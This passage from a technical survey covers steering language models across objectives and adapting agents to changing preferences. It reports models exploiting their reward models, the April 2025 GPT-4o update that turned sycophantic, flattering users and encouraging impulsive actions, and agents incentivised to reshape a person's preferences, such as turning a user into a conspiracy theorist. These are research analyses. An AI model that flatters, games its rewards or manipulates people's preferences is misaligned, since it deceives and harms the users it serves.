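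Varying both the mixture weights and the reward weights during training gave much better control than varying only one set. In a test on Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved average helpfulness by up to 1.93 points when both sets had varied in training. The range was only 0.12 when the mixture varied but the reward weights were kept equal, and 0.14 when the reward weights varied but the mixture was fixed. Karouzos and Aletras leave open whether the two sets of weights have to match.

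On the same model, LambdaMix reached a hypervolume of 0.874 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.776 for the next-best method. It also had the largest hypervolume on two other Qwen models. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes between separately trained adapters did better.

Changing the weights on different objectives can shift a model's behaviour enough to be useful. On maths problems with formatting instructions, moving all the weight from compliance to correctness raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 47% to 95% and lowered its compliance with the instructions from 98% to 75%.

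These are averages, and a single reply can go against the trend. For a question about manipulative marketing, Karouzos and Aletras show replies at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, with harmlessness scores of 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8. The reply at equal weights scored as the most harmful of the three.

### Averaging separately tuned models

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, do the mixing after training. An engineer tunes one copy of the model for each dimension, then averages the copies parameter by parameter:

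$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i .$$

If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful copy and 0.6 in the harmless one, a helpfulness weight of 0.75 gives a weighted average of 0.3. Two dimensions require only two training runs, and the averaged model generates text as fast as an ordinary one.

However, averaging parameters is not the same as averaging behaviour. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two parameters in turn. One copy has parameters 1 and 3, and the other has 3 and 1, so both multiply the input by 3. Their average has parameters 2 and 2, so it multiplies the input by 4. This matters less when the copies' parameters have stayed close together, which is why the copies must share an architecture and a starting point. But training does not ensure that the averages behave well. LambdaMix avoids this problem by training its adapters together at many different mixtures.

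### Mixing while the model writes

Multi-objective decoding leaves the separately tuned models as they are and combines their predictions for each token. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the combination takes place on the scale of log-probabilities, which amounts to

$$p(\text{token}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(\text{token})^{w_i}.$$

Suppose a reply can start with either "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpful model assigns "Sure" a probability of 80%, and the harmless model assigns it 10%. The combined probability of "Sure" is 40% with equal weights and 66% with a helpfulness weight of 0.8. The models must share a vocabulary, and all of them must run for every token.

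This has the same form as the weighted planners in TORA, and it is also only approximate. Multiplying the models' probabilities for whole replies would give the intended trade-off, but multiplying them one token at a time ignores how much their predictions for the rest of the reply will overlap.

MATO needs no tuned models at all. It runs one model with several different instructions and treats the change in each token's probability as a reward:

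$$\hat R_i(\text{token}) = \beta \log \frac{p(\text{token}\mid \text{text so far},\, \text{instruction } i)}{p(\text{token}\mid \text{text so far})}.$$

If an instruction to write for beginners raises a word's probability from 10% to 20%, the word earns 0.69β for that preference. For each new token, MATO does the following:

1. *Run the model several times.* It runs once without instructions, once with each instruction alone and once with all of them together.
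2. *Check the reply so far.* It adds up the rewards that each preference has earned.
3. *Adjust the weights.* Preferences that have earned less get more weight.
4. *Merge the predictions.* It multiplies the single-instruction predictions, using the adjusted weights, and then multiplies by the prediction with all the instructions.
5. *Strengthen the effect.* It runs 80 small updates that move the result further from the uninstructed prediction, with a penalty for straying from the merged one.

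The third step uses

$$w_i^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; w_i\, e^{-\hat R_i/\tau},$$

where R̂ᵢ is now the total so far and τ sets how firmly the user's weights hold. Suppose a user puts 0.9 on expertise and 0.1 on accessibility, and the reply so far has earned 3 for expertise and 0 for accessibility. With τ = 1, the weight on expertise drops from 0.9 to 0.31. This stops the model from neglecting a preference, but it can also overrule what the user asked for. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the rewards for different preferences to be on comparable scales, which makes this adjustment harder to justify.

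The test of MATO used 945 questions, each with four preferences from a list of 107, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Without any instructions, 34% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies adequately met all four preferences. This rose to 66% when the preferences were in the prompt and 73% with MATO. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 43%, 70% and 75%. Most of the benefit thus comes from stating the preferences.

### Smooth trade-offs or better replies

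Luo and colleagues also compared MATO with trained methods on humour and helpfulness, using Qwen3-8B. Multi-objective RLHF, RiC and multi-objective decoding gave smoother, more evenly spaced trade-offs but generally scored lower than the training-free methods. Stating the weights in the prompt gave good replies but poor control. MATO had the best Pareto front of the training-free methods.

The trained models' lower scores are surprising because the two reward models that scored the test also provided the training rewards. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models scored lower because the test prompts differed from the training prompts. They also found that the trained models exploited the reward models, but that should have raised the scores.

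The choice of starting model may explain part of the result. Qwen3-8B follows instructions well, so a prompt can achieve much of the steering. Lee and colleagues used the older Llama-2-7B and found that prompting alone hardly changed its replies. Their trained model covered a range four to five times as wide as prompting did, even on a pair of dimensions it had not trained on. Training may therefore be less important for newer models, though no study here compares old and new models under the same conditions.

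Avoiding training also makes each reply slower. In Luo and colleagues' tests, multi-objective RLHF took 144 hours to train and 0.05 seconds per token to run. Multi-objective decoding took 131 hours to train and 0.12 seconds per token. MATO needed no training but took 0.16 seconds per token, so a 300-token reply would take 48 seconds, compared with 15 for multi-objective RLHF. The slower replies are acceptable for a preference someone has just thought of, but training is the better choice for a preference that millions of people share.

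### Choosing which weights to practise

A model that takes the weights as an input must be trained on weights drawn from some distribution. Some trade-offs need more training than others, so uniform sampling may not be the best choice. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on near-equal weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but badly for humour and helpfulness, where the model covered only a small part of the Pareto front.

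Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. It draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α for each dimension. If every α is 1, all weight vectors are equally likely. Raising one of them shifts practice towards that dimension. Each round has three steps:

1. *Probe.* The algorithm draws eight weight vectors, generates a reply for each and compares the weighted scores.
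2. *Shift.* It raises α for the dimensions that had high weights in low-scoring cases, and lowers α for those that had high weights in high-scoring cases.
3. *Train.* It draws 64 weight vectors from the new distribution, writes each into a prompt as percentages and updates the model with PPO.

With two dimensions, raising α for helpfulness from 1 to 2 increases the chance that the helpfulness weight exceeds 0.9 from 10% to 19%. The model then faces an adversary that repeatedly searches for the weights on which the model performs worst.

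However, a reply can score low even when the model could not have done better. To compare different dimensions, the adversary uses each reply's approximate rank within the batch, from 0 to 1. Suppose a reply for weights of (0.9, 0.1) ranks 0.9 on the first dimension and 0.1 on the second. Its weighted score is 0.82. A reply for equal weights that ranks 0.5 on both dimensions has a weighted score of only 0.5. The adversary would therefore shift training toward equal weights, even if neither reply could be improved. Measuring the gap from the best achievable score would avoid this, but that score is unknown.

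The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a set of prompts for testing safety. The lowest weighted reward is the weighted reward each method got at the weights where it performed worst.

| Method | How the weights enter | GPU-hours | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | Average of tuned models | 18.5 | 8.8 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | Average of models tuned on mixed rewards | At least 18.8 | 9.5 | 0.41 |
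| RiC | Target rewards in the prompt | 20.1 | 6.6 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | Adapter parameters, with a fixed distribution of weights | 20.4 | 7.7 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | Percentages in the prompt | 9.0 | 10.6 | 0.76 |

These methods differ in many ways, so the table does not isolate the benefit of the adversary. A separate test compared the adversary with three fixed distributions, one of them uniform. The adversary improved results modestly on harmlessness and helpfulness and much more on humour and helpfulness, though the evidence is only plotted fronts, without hypervolumes. On summaries, where the two dimensions hardly conflict, MAESTRO's hypervolume was almost the same as Bone Soups' (1.48 against 1.47), and its lowest weighted reward was slightly worse.

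### Tolerating a loss on one dimension

Pareto-Lenient Consensus changes how the rewards are combined. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that plain weighting can get stuck when the updates for different dimensions cancel out. A better model may exist, but reaching it means temporarily doing worse on one dimension.

Their algorithm looks at the advantage *A*ᵢ of each token on each dimension. If a token is bad for dimension *k* but good for the others overall, the algorithm shrinks the penalty from *k*:

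$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{j\neq k} w_j A_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{j\neq k} w_j^2}}, \qquad m_k = \frac{2}{1+e^{S_k/\tau}}, \qquad \hat A = \sum_i w_i\, m_i A_i .$$

In every other case, *m*ₖ is 1. Suppose a token has an advantage of 2 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness. At equal weights, the total without multipliers is −0.5, so training makes the token less likely. With τ = 1, the multiplier for harmlessness is 0.24, which raises the total to 0.64 and makes the token more likely.

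This is risky if the suppressed dimension is a safety restraint. With only two dimensions, the weights cancel out of *S*ₖ, so the multiplier is the same however much the user cares about harmlessness. If harmlessness has a weight of 0.9, plain weighting gives the same token a total of −2.5, which strongly discourages it. With τ = 0.05, the best setting in Tan and colleagues' tests, the multiplier is almost zero and the total is 0.2, so the token becomes more likely even though it scores badly on harmlessness.

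The leniency should fade as the others stop gaining, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that noisy estimates could keep it active for a long time. The value of τ also seems to affect the trade-off. When τ increased from 0.01 to 0.05, humour rose from 0.97 to 1.69 and helpfulness fell from 1.71 to 0.83.

In practice, harmlessness did not suffer at equal weights. With Llama-3.1-8B, a language model acting as judge gave the method an average score of 7.49 across helpfulness and harmlessness, against 7.03 for the next best multi-objective method. Its harmlessness score of 9.28 was the highest of any method. When Tan and colleagues removed the leniency, leaving something close to plain weighting, the rewards levelled off at a lower level during training. They show this only as curves. The test also did not use a high weight on harmlessness, where the formula looks most dangerous.

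### When one reward drowns out another

Weights have little effect if one reward varies much more than the others. Suppose the model writes four replies to a prompt, with helpfulness scores of 0 or 10 and harmlessness scores of 0 or 1, and the owner wants to weight the two equally. A common procedure adds the weighted rewards, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. The alternative normalizes each reward this way before adding them.

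| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Added, then normalised | Normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 10 | 1 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Helpful but harmful | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Unhelpful but harmless | 0 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Unhelpful and harmful | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −1 |

In the fourth column, training strongly encourages the helpful but harmful reply and discourages the harmless but unhelpful one. Normalising the total doesn't help because it rescales both rewards by the same amount. In the last column, the two replies tie, as expected with equal weights.

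Normalising each reward separately has a drawback too. If the harmlessness scores had been 0.50 and 0.51, the last column would be the same. A difference that hardly matters, or that is only noise in the reward model, would count as much as a ten-point difference in helpfulness. How much a point of one reward counts relative to a point of the other also changes from one prompt to the next.

Karouzos and Aletras compared two kinds of normalisation in LambdaMix. One normalises each reward separately, as in GDPO, another 2026 algorithm, and the other normalises only the total reward. Separate normalisation raised hypervolume on all four language models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the reward models use arbitrary scales. On Qwen3.5-9B, hypervolume rose from 0.848 to 0.874.

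On maths problems with instructions, separate normalisation helped two models and hurt two. The largest loss was on Qwen3-4B, from 0.737 to 0.656. The scores in this task already ran from 0 to 1, so there was less of a scale problem to fix. In a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording, separate normalisation hurt both models tested. It looks like a sensible default for learned rewards with unrelated units, but not for rewards whose scales are already meaningful.

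### When the model exploits one reward

Putting rewards on the same scale does not correct errors in any of them. If one reward model overrates long, confident answers, a reply can gain five points from this error, lose four points on harmlessness, and still have a higher total under equal weights. The trade-off then depends on which reward is easiest to exploit.

Scoring the same replies with a measure that wasn't used in training can reveal the problem. When Lee and colleagues did this with new reward models, RiC's results collapsed, although it had trained well on the original ones, while MAESTRO stayed ahead. In Tan and colleagues' results, a model apparently trained only for harmlessness scored 1.12 on the harmlessness reward, against 0.18 for Pareto-Lenient Consensus, but the judge gave Pareto-Lenient Consensus the higher score, 9.28 against 8.71. At least one of the two measures, possibly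 the judge, must be wrong about which model is more harmless.

A related failure reached users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

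The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

A new reward signal can outweigh a restraint even if nobody reduces the restraint's weight. If the main signal subtracts 1 point from a flattering reply's score and a new signal adds 1.5, the total rises from −1 to 0.5. OpenAI did not publish its weights or scores, so outsiders cannot tell how closely this example matches what happened. User ratings also give a model an incentive to influence what users approve of, which is a separate problem.

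Results looked good in OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the model because the other results were good. It later said it would add such tests and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the numbers looked good.

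## Updating the agent when preferences drift

The steerable robots and language models described so far change their behaviour when someone changes the weights or targets. If an owner's preferences change and she doesn't say so, the agent must also notice that its estimate of them is out of date and work out what she wants now. AlignDiff's switching test tested neither ability, because it gave the robot each new target.

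### Inferring new weights from choices

Suppose the robot's estimate of its owner's weights is 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for human likeness, with a 10% chance that her speed weight has dropped to 0.3. It shows her two clips. One leads by 2 on speed and trails by 2 on human likeness, and she picks the other, more lifelike one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with the old weights would do this 23% of the time and someone with the new weights 69%. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the starting probabilities:

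$$P(\text{new weights}\mid\text{choice}) = \frac{0.1\times 0.69}{0.1\times 0.69 + 0.9\times 0.23} \approx 0.25.$$

Three more choices like this raise the probability to 50%, then 75%, then 90%. Corrections work the same way, because telling the robot to slow down amounts to choosing a slower walk over the current one. A robot with more than two hypotheses can do the same calculation for every weight vector on a grid.

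Ordinary Bayesian updating assumes that the true weights never change. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and she picks the fast clip 20 times, she then has to pick the lifelike one 17 times before the other hypothesis becomes more likely. The robot can respond faster if it allows for a possible switch in her weights before every choice. With a 1% chance of switching in either direction, four lifelike choices are enough. But the robot then never becomes quite certain which hypothesis is true, and a few careless answers can mislead it.

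The agent also has to keep offering alternatives, or the owner cannot reveal a new taste. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises reviews and learns how much each reader cares about different aspects. In a simulation where the reader's interest shifted gradually from one aspect to another, the system's estimates tracked the change with a delay. A version that chose its material partly at random recovered better than one that did not.

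### Discounting old feedback

A simpler method gives older comparisons less weight. Each comparison gets a weight of γᵏ, where *k* is the number of comparisons that have arrived since and γ is between 0 and 1. The newest *n* comparisons outweigh all earlier ones once γⁿ falls below one half. That takes 69 comparisons if γ is 0.99, and 7 if γ is 0.9.

Faster forgetting makes the estimate noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an equally precise average. For a long history it is

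$$\frac{(\sum_k \gamma^k)^2}{\sum_k \gamma^{2k}} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

or 199 for a factor of 0.99 and 19 for 0.9. The random error is about three times as large with the lower factor, so the estimated weights will wander even if the owner's preferences are perfectly steady.

### Non-stationary preference optimisation

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add discounting to direct preference optimisation, the method TORA uses to specialise its planners. Each comparison needs a date *t*ᵢ. If *T* is the present, the loss is

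$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right]\right),$$

where *y*⁺ is the preferred reply, *y*⁻ the other one and π_ref the starting model. Without the power of γ, this is the ordinary loss. Here γ applies per time step, so with γ = 0.95 a comparison 14 steps older than the newest counts about half as much.

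Son and colleagues let preferences change suddenly or gradually, but they limit the total change. If θ*ₜ are the ideal parameters at time *t*, they assume that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t \rVert \le B_T .$$

A sudden jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) uses 1.41 of this budget, and a gradual quarter-turn between the same points uses 1.57. Going there and back uses twice as much.

Their main result bounds the regret *R*, which is how much less reward the trained policy earns than the ideal one, judged by today's preferences:

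$$R = \tilde O\!\left(d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\right).$$

Here *d* is the number of features that describe a reply, *n* is the number of comparisons, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The bound grows in proportion to the number of features and with the square root of the total drift, and it shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving it therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods for fixed preferences need four times as many to halve theirs.

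The proof covers policies whose scores are linear in known features, and it requires data from every time step. It sets γ to 1 − √(*B*_T/(*dT*)), which requires knowing the drift budget in advance. With a budget *B*_T of 3, *d* = 8 features and *T* = 100 time steps, γ is 0.94. If preferences drift at a steady rate, the budget grows as fast as the data, and the bound stops shrinking even as more feedback arrives.

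Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. In one, they trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One reward model labelled the earlier comparisons, and a different one labelled the later comparisons and the test data. When the two models disagreed about most pairs and the switch came late, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. When they disagreed about 70% of pairs or fewer, or there was no switch, ordinary training did as well as discounting. In another experiment, the labels shifted gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the date to the prompt hardly helped.

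A third experiment, in which labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, is less convincing because Son and colleagues calculated γ from the true time of the switch, which a deployed system would not know. This gave a γ of 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. The first two experiments used a fixed γ of 0.95, so the benefit of discounting doesn't depend on knowing when the switch happens.

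### Forgetting only what has changed

Someone who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones, but discounting forgets both preferences at the same rate. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, try to forget selectively. Their system chooses among replies from different language models, using a small network that predicts each user's ratings. It also tracks how uncertain each prediction is and keeps a running average of its errors for each user. Each interaction has four steps:

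1. *Choose a reply.* The system adds a bonus to each predicted rating, proportional to the user's running error times the uncertainty about that reply. It picks the highest total.
2. *Check for surprise.* It compares the error in its prediction with the running error.
3. *Restore uncertainty.* If the error is larger, it raises the uncertainty for replies with similar features and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.
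4. *Update the running error.* The new value is 0.3 times the old one plus 0.7 times the latest error.

Suppose the system's running prediction error for a user is 0.1, and she gives a rating of 0.3 where it predicted 0.8. The running error rises to 0.38, so the system experiments more. If the next two predictions are each off by 0.05, the running error falls to 0.08.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy describe this as detecting a shift within one interaction. The running error does respond that quickly, but it responds the same way to a careless rating. The system restored uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, which seems too often for every case to be a change of mind. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary experimenting.

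The system was tested on PRISM, a set of chatbot ratings that Kirk and colleagues later followed up, with simulated changes in users' preferences. With moderate drift, it scored 4 points higher on a 100-point scale than always choosing the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount older data or use only recent data. Without drift, it did about as well as always choosing the highest predicted rating. A model that stopped learning before the change scored 48, worse than the 54 for choosing at random.

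The accompanying regret bound is much less informative. With the experiment's settings, and ignoring constants, it allows a loss of about 215 for each user whose preferences changed. Each such user had about 33 interactions with rewards between 0 and 1, so she could lose at most about 33.

### Choosing again among learned policies

Once the agent has a new estimate of the user's preferences, it may already have a suitable policy. *Adaptive Alignment*, by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, proposes training a library of policies in advance. The agent would then use signals from the user to switch between them as preferences shift. This avoids retraining, and engineers could check every policy before release, but it works only if the library contains a policy close to what the user now wants. The abstract describes the framework's expected advantages and assumptions but mentions no experiment,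 so it gives no evidence that switching policies this way works.

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) treats shifting preferences as an open problem for AI agents that manage projects. In its model, a stakeholder's weights on cost, speed and quality can change over time, and the agent may not be able to observe them.

### Auctions among objectives

Sometimes the list of objectives itself changes. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) give the example of a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Requests appear when cats get hungry and disappear when they wander off. Each request gets its own copy of a trained policy, so the system can add or remove objectives without retraining.

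At regular intervals, every policy submits an action and a bid. The highest bidder controls the robot for a fixed number of steps, and ties are broken at random. A reward penalty for bidding discourages policies from always bidding the maximum. The penalty applies only to the winner under the "Winner-Pays" rule and to every policy under "All-Pay".

Suppose control is worth 3 to the policy for a cat that is about to leave and 1 to the policy for a cat that is staying. If each unit of bid costs 0.5, the first policy can afford to bid up to 6 and the second only up to 2. Shabadi and Mallik prove that under Winner-Pays, the policy with the most to gain wins in any equilibrium without random bids. Its lead must exceed the cost of one unit, and the maximum bid must be high enough. Under All-Pay with at least three policies, the equilibrium bids are random. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two largest gains,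 the most urgent policy wins with probability

$$1-\frac{G_2}{2G_1}.$$

This is 83% for gains of 3 and 1, but only 52% for gains of 3 and 2.9.

The table gives average scores over ten training runs. In the cat task, the score is the number of requests met minus the number that expired. The other two tasks are Atari games in which each enemy ship counts as an objective. Deep W-learning is an earlier method that also trains separate policies and estimates how urgent it is for each to control the agent.

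| Method | Cat feeding | Assault | Air Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, All-Pay | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Auction, Winner-Pays | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |
| Best single policy trained with PPO | −14.2 | 359 | 3,549 |

The auction trained with eight cats still performed well with 14. Its lead over a single policy was much smaller in Air Raid, where the policies saw four frames at a time, than in Assault, where they saw one. Shabadi and Mallik suspect that seeing only one frame hurt the single policy. They acknowledge that the robot may feed one urgent cat in a corner while several less urgent ones wait together elsewhere, even if feeding the group would be better overall.

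Auctions suit objectives that can take turns controlling the agent. Speed and human likeness matter at every step, so alternating control between them would probably produce a walk that switches between two gaits. The auction also relies on something else to signal new requests, and its objectives are all of the same kind, so it does not help when someone gradually comes to value speed more or less.

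### How fast people's preferences change

The best recent evidence concerns moral judgements. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person made 60 choices per session, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

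Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 people who were least stable on both measures, a model's errors usually increased with time since training. Other people came to rely on fewer features of the patients, and may have been either working out what mattered to them or tired. Their choices alone don't show which, and an agent should follow the change only in the first case.

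People can judge the same chatbot replies inconsistently, even within days, but little of this inconsistency looks like drift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply again in 74% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines inconsistent ratings that PRISM participants gave to identical replies. It attributes 57% of the cases to content that gave people no real basis for a preference, such as a simple greeting, and 32% to questions that people could reasonably judge by several standards.

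Over longer periods, the evidence is mostly indirect. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses records of what people engaged with online to identify 1,554 sustained patterns of interest. People kept returning to the same category in 77% of these patterns and lost interest in 13%. However, these are interests in content rather than in how an AI behaves, and the platforms may have shaped them. The month-long experiment by Shi and colleagues found that using the AI changed people's preferences about AI. None of these studies shows how fast preferences about an agent's behaviour drift when the agent isn't influencing them, so engineers have little basis for choosing a discount factor.

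### Benchmarks with changing users

Several benchmarks for language-model assistants now include users whose preferences change between sessions. In the PersonaMem-Evo part of *EvoArena* (2026), about 85% of eligible preferences are planned to change, each between one and five times. The assistant has to work out the current preference from conversations that only imply it. *HorizonBench* (2026) also includes life events that imply a new preference before the user mentions it. Its scoring distinguishes following an outdated preference from failing to retrieve the relevant information, which earlier benchmarks counted as the same error.

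An assistant needs to remember a user's preferences and apply them only where they belong. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests assistants over 99 sessions with four simulated users. Systems that searched past conversations rarely found the relevant preference when they needed it. Assistants that kept notes in files did better, but they applied preferences where they didn't belong. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) address this problem by storing each belief about the user with its evidence, the situations it covers and whether it still holds. They report the best results among memory systems on two benchmarks.

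Most of these users are simulated, so a designer decided when and how their preferences would change. *AlpsBench* (2026) uses real conversations instead and also finds that current models struggle with preference drift.

### Telling drift from other causes

When an owner's choices no longer fit the agent's estimate, drift is only one possible reason.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Response |
|---|---|---|
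| Noise | Repeated answers differ as often within an hour as a month apart | Collect more answers and keep the old ones |
| Different context | Her old choices return when the old circumstances do | Store separate weights for each context |
| Mistaken first estimate | One new set of weights fits both old and new answers | Refit to all the answers without discounting |
| Drift in weights | Old and new answers each fit some weights, but not the same ones | Discount the old answers |
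| Drift in meaning | No weights fit the new answers | Collect new comparisons for each dimension |

Repeating a question helps measure the noise in a person's answers. If someone gives the opposite of her real preference 10% of the time, two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time, even minutes apart. If her answers a month apart differ 30% of the time, about 19% of her underlying preferences have changed. Keswani and colleagues' design allows this comparison because it repeats choices within and between sessions.

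An error in the first estimate of a person's preferences is easy to confuse with drift. If the early clips all showed the same energy use, the owner may start picking low-energy walks only when later clips differ in this, even though her preferences haven't changed. Discounting her older answers would then discard good information about speed and gait.

### When the agent should ask

Asking is worthwhile if the answer is likely to improve the agent's behaviour enough to justify the interruption. For example, the owner's weight on speed may have fallen from 0.8 to 0.3. Policies A and C from earlier have returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10), so A is worth 8 to her under the old weights and 3 under the new ones, while C is worth 2 and then 7. The table shows the expected value of the next walk, with and without a truthful answer about her weights.

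| Lifelike choices so far | Chance of new weights | Best policy without asking | Value without asking | Value after asking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | A | 7.50 | 7.90 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 25% | A | 6.75 | 7.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | A | 5.50 | 7.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 75% | C | 5.75 | 7.25 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 90% | C | 6.50 | 7.10 | 0.60 |

If the penalty for interrupting her is 1.8, the robot should ask after two lifelike choices, but not after one or four. The gain from asking is larger if her answer will also guide later walks. If every policy were about equally good under both sets of weights, asking would be pointless however uncertain the robot was.

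The robot should also choose its question carefully. Keswani and colleagues argue that people's choices need to be supplemented with their reasons, because the same change in choices can have several causes. If the owner has started picking slower walks, the robot can ask whether she wants this only today or from now on. Her answer can distinguish a change of context from drift, which showing her more pairs of clips on the same day could not do.

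## Limiting the agent's influence on preferences

Tracking a person's new preferences does not solve the problem if the agent caused the change, because the agent may have produced preferences that are easy to satisfy. To limit this influence, someone has to decide whether the person's judgement of the agent from before or after the change should count.

### A decision process in which the judge can change

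Carroll and colleagues extend the usual Markov decision process to describe this problem. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a cognitive state θ, which includes whatever affects the person's judgement of the agent, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*_θ. For the robot, θ could be the owner's weight vector, and *R*_θ would be the weighted sum of the reward vector. The agent's action *a* affects both the ordinary state *s* and the cognitive state, with probabilities

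$$P(s_{t+1},\,\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\,\theta_t,\,a_t).$$

A policy influences a person if her cognitive states develop differently under it than they would if the agent did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences her. These definitions include accidental side effects. They also require defining "doing nothing", which is hard for a system that always has to show people something.

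A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to hold. If one policy is best by all of these reward functions, it doesn't matter which of them is used to judge policies. Otherwise, someone has to choose between them, and even perfect knowledge of them all would not be enough to determine which to use.

### The conspiracy example

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions differently:

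| Bob's state when he judges | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The payoffs for doing nothing come from a second example, about exercise, which Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical to this one. Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he stopped believing them. No policy can satisfy both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

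Suppose the system maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores each later one at 100. Over *H* steps the total is

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2),$$

compared with 10*H* for doing nothing. With two steps, influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. With three steps, influence earns 100 against 30, and with ten it earns 800 against 100. The system therefore influences Bob whenever *H* is greater than 2. This would still be true if natural Bob gave doing nothing a score of 0.

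Natural Bob could try to prevent this by scoring the first step much lower, in proportion to the number of steps ahead. But influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this back-and-forth would never end.

Learned rewards have a further problem, because comparisons show only differences in reward. If we subtract 150 from both of influenced Bob's scores, he still prefers conspiracy theories to nothing by 200, so he would make the same choices. But each later step of influence now earns −50, so influence is never worthwhile. Whether the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist can therefore depend on a constant that his choices within each state do not determine.

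### Locking in the first preference

Judging every step by the preferences Bob had at the start seems safer. If he starts in his natural state, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at every step, so the system leaves him alone. This also avoids the problem with constants, since all the scores come from one reward function.

But suppose he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. Showing him conspiracy theories then earns 100 at every step, even if he later starts to doubt them. If he returns to his natural state by chance, the best policy is to influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same. The discounting methods for drift have this weakness too, since they replace old answers with new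 ones regardless of what caused the change.

An agent that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become a poet, and it should do so according to his initial preferences. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still judges by his initial preferences, even though he no longer has that ambition.

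### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They differ in which version of the person scores the agent's actions.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Influence it can reward | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Changes that make later steps score higher | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
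| Final reward | The person at the end | Changes that make her approve in retrospect | Influences Bob even with only one step |
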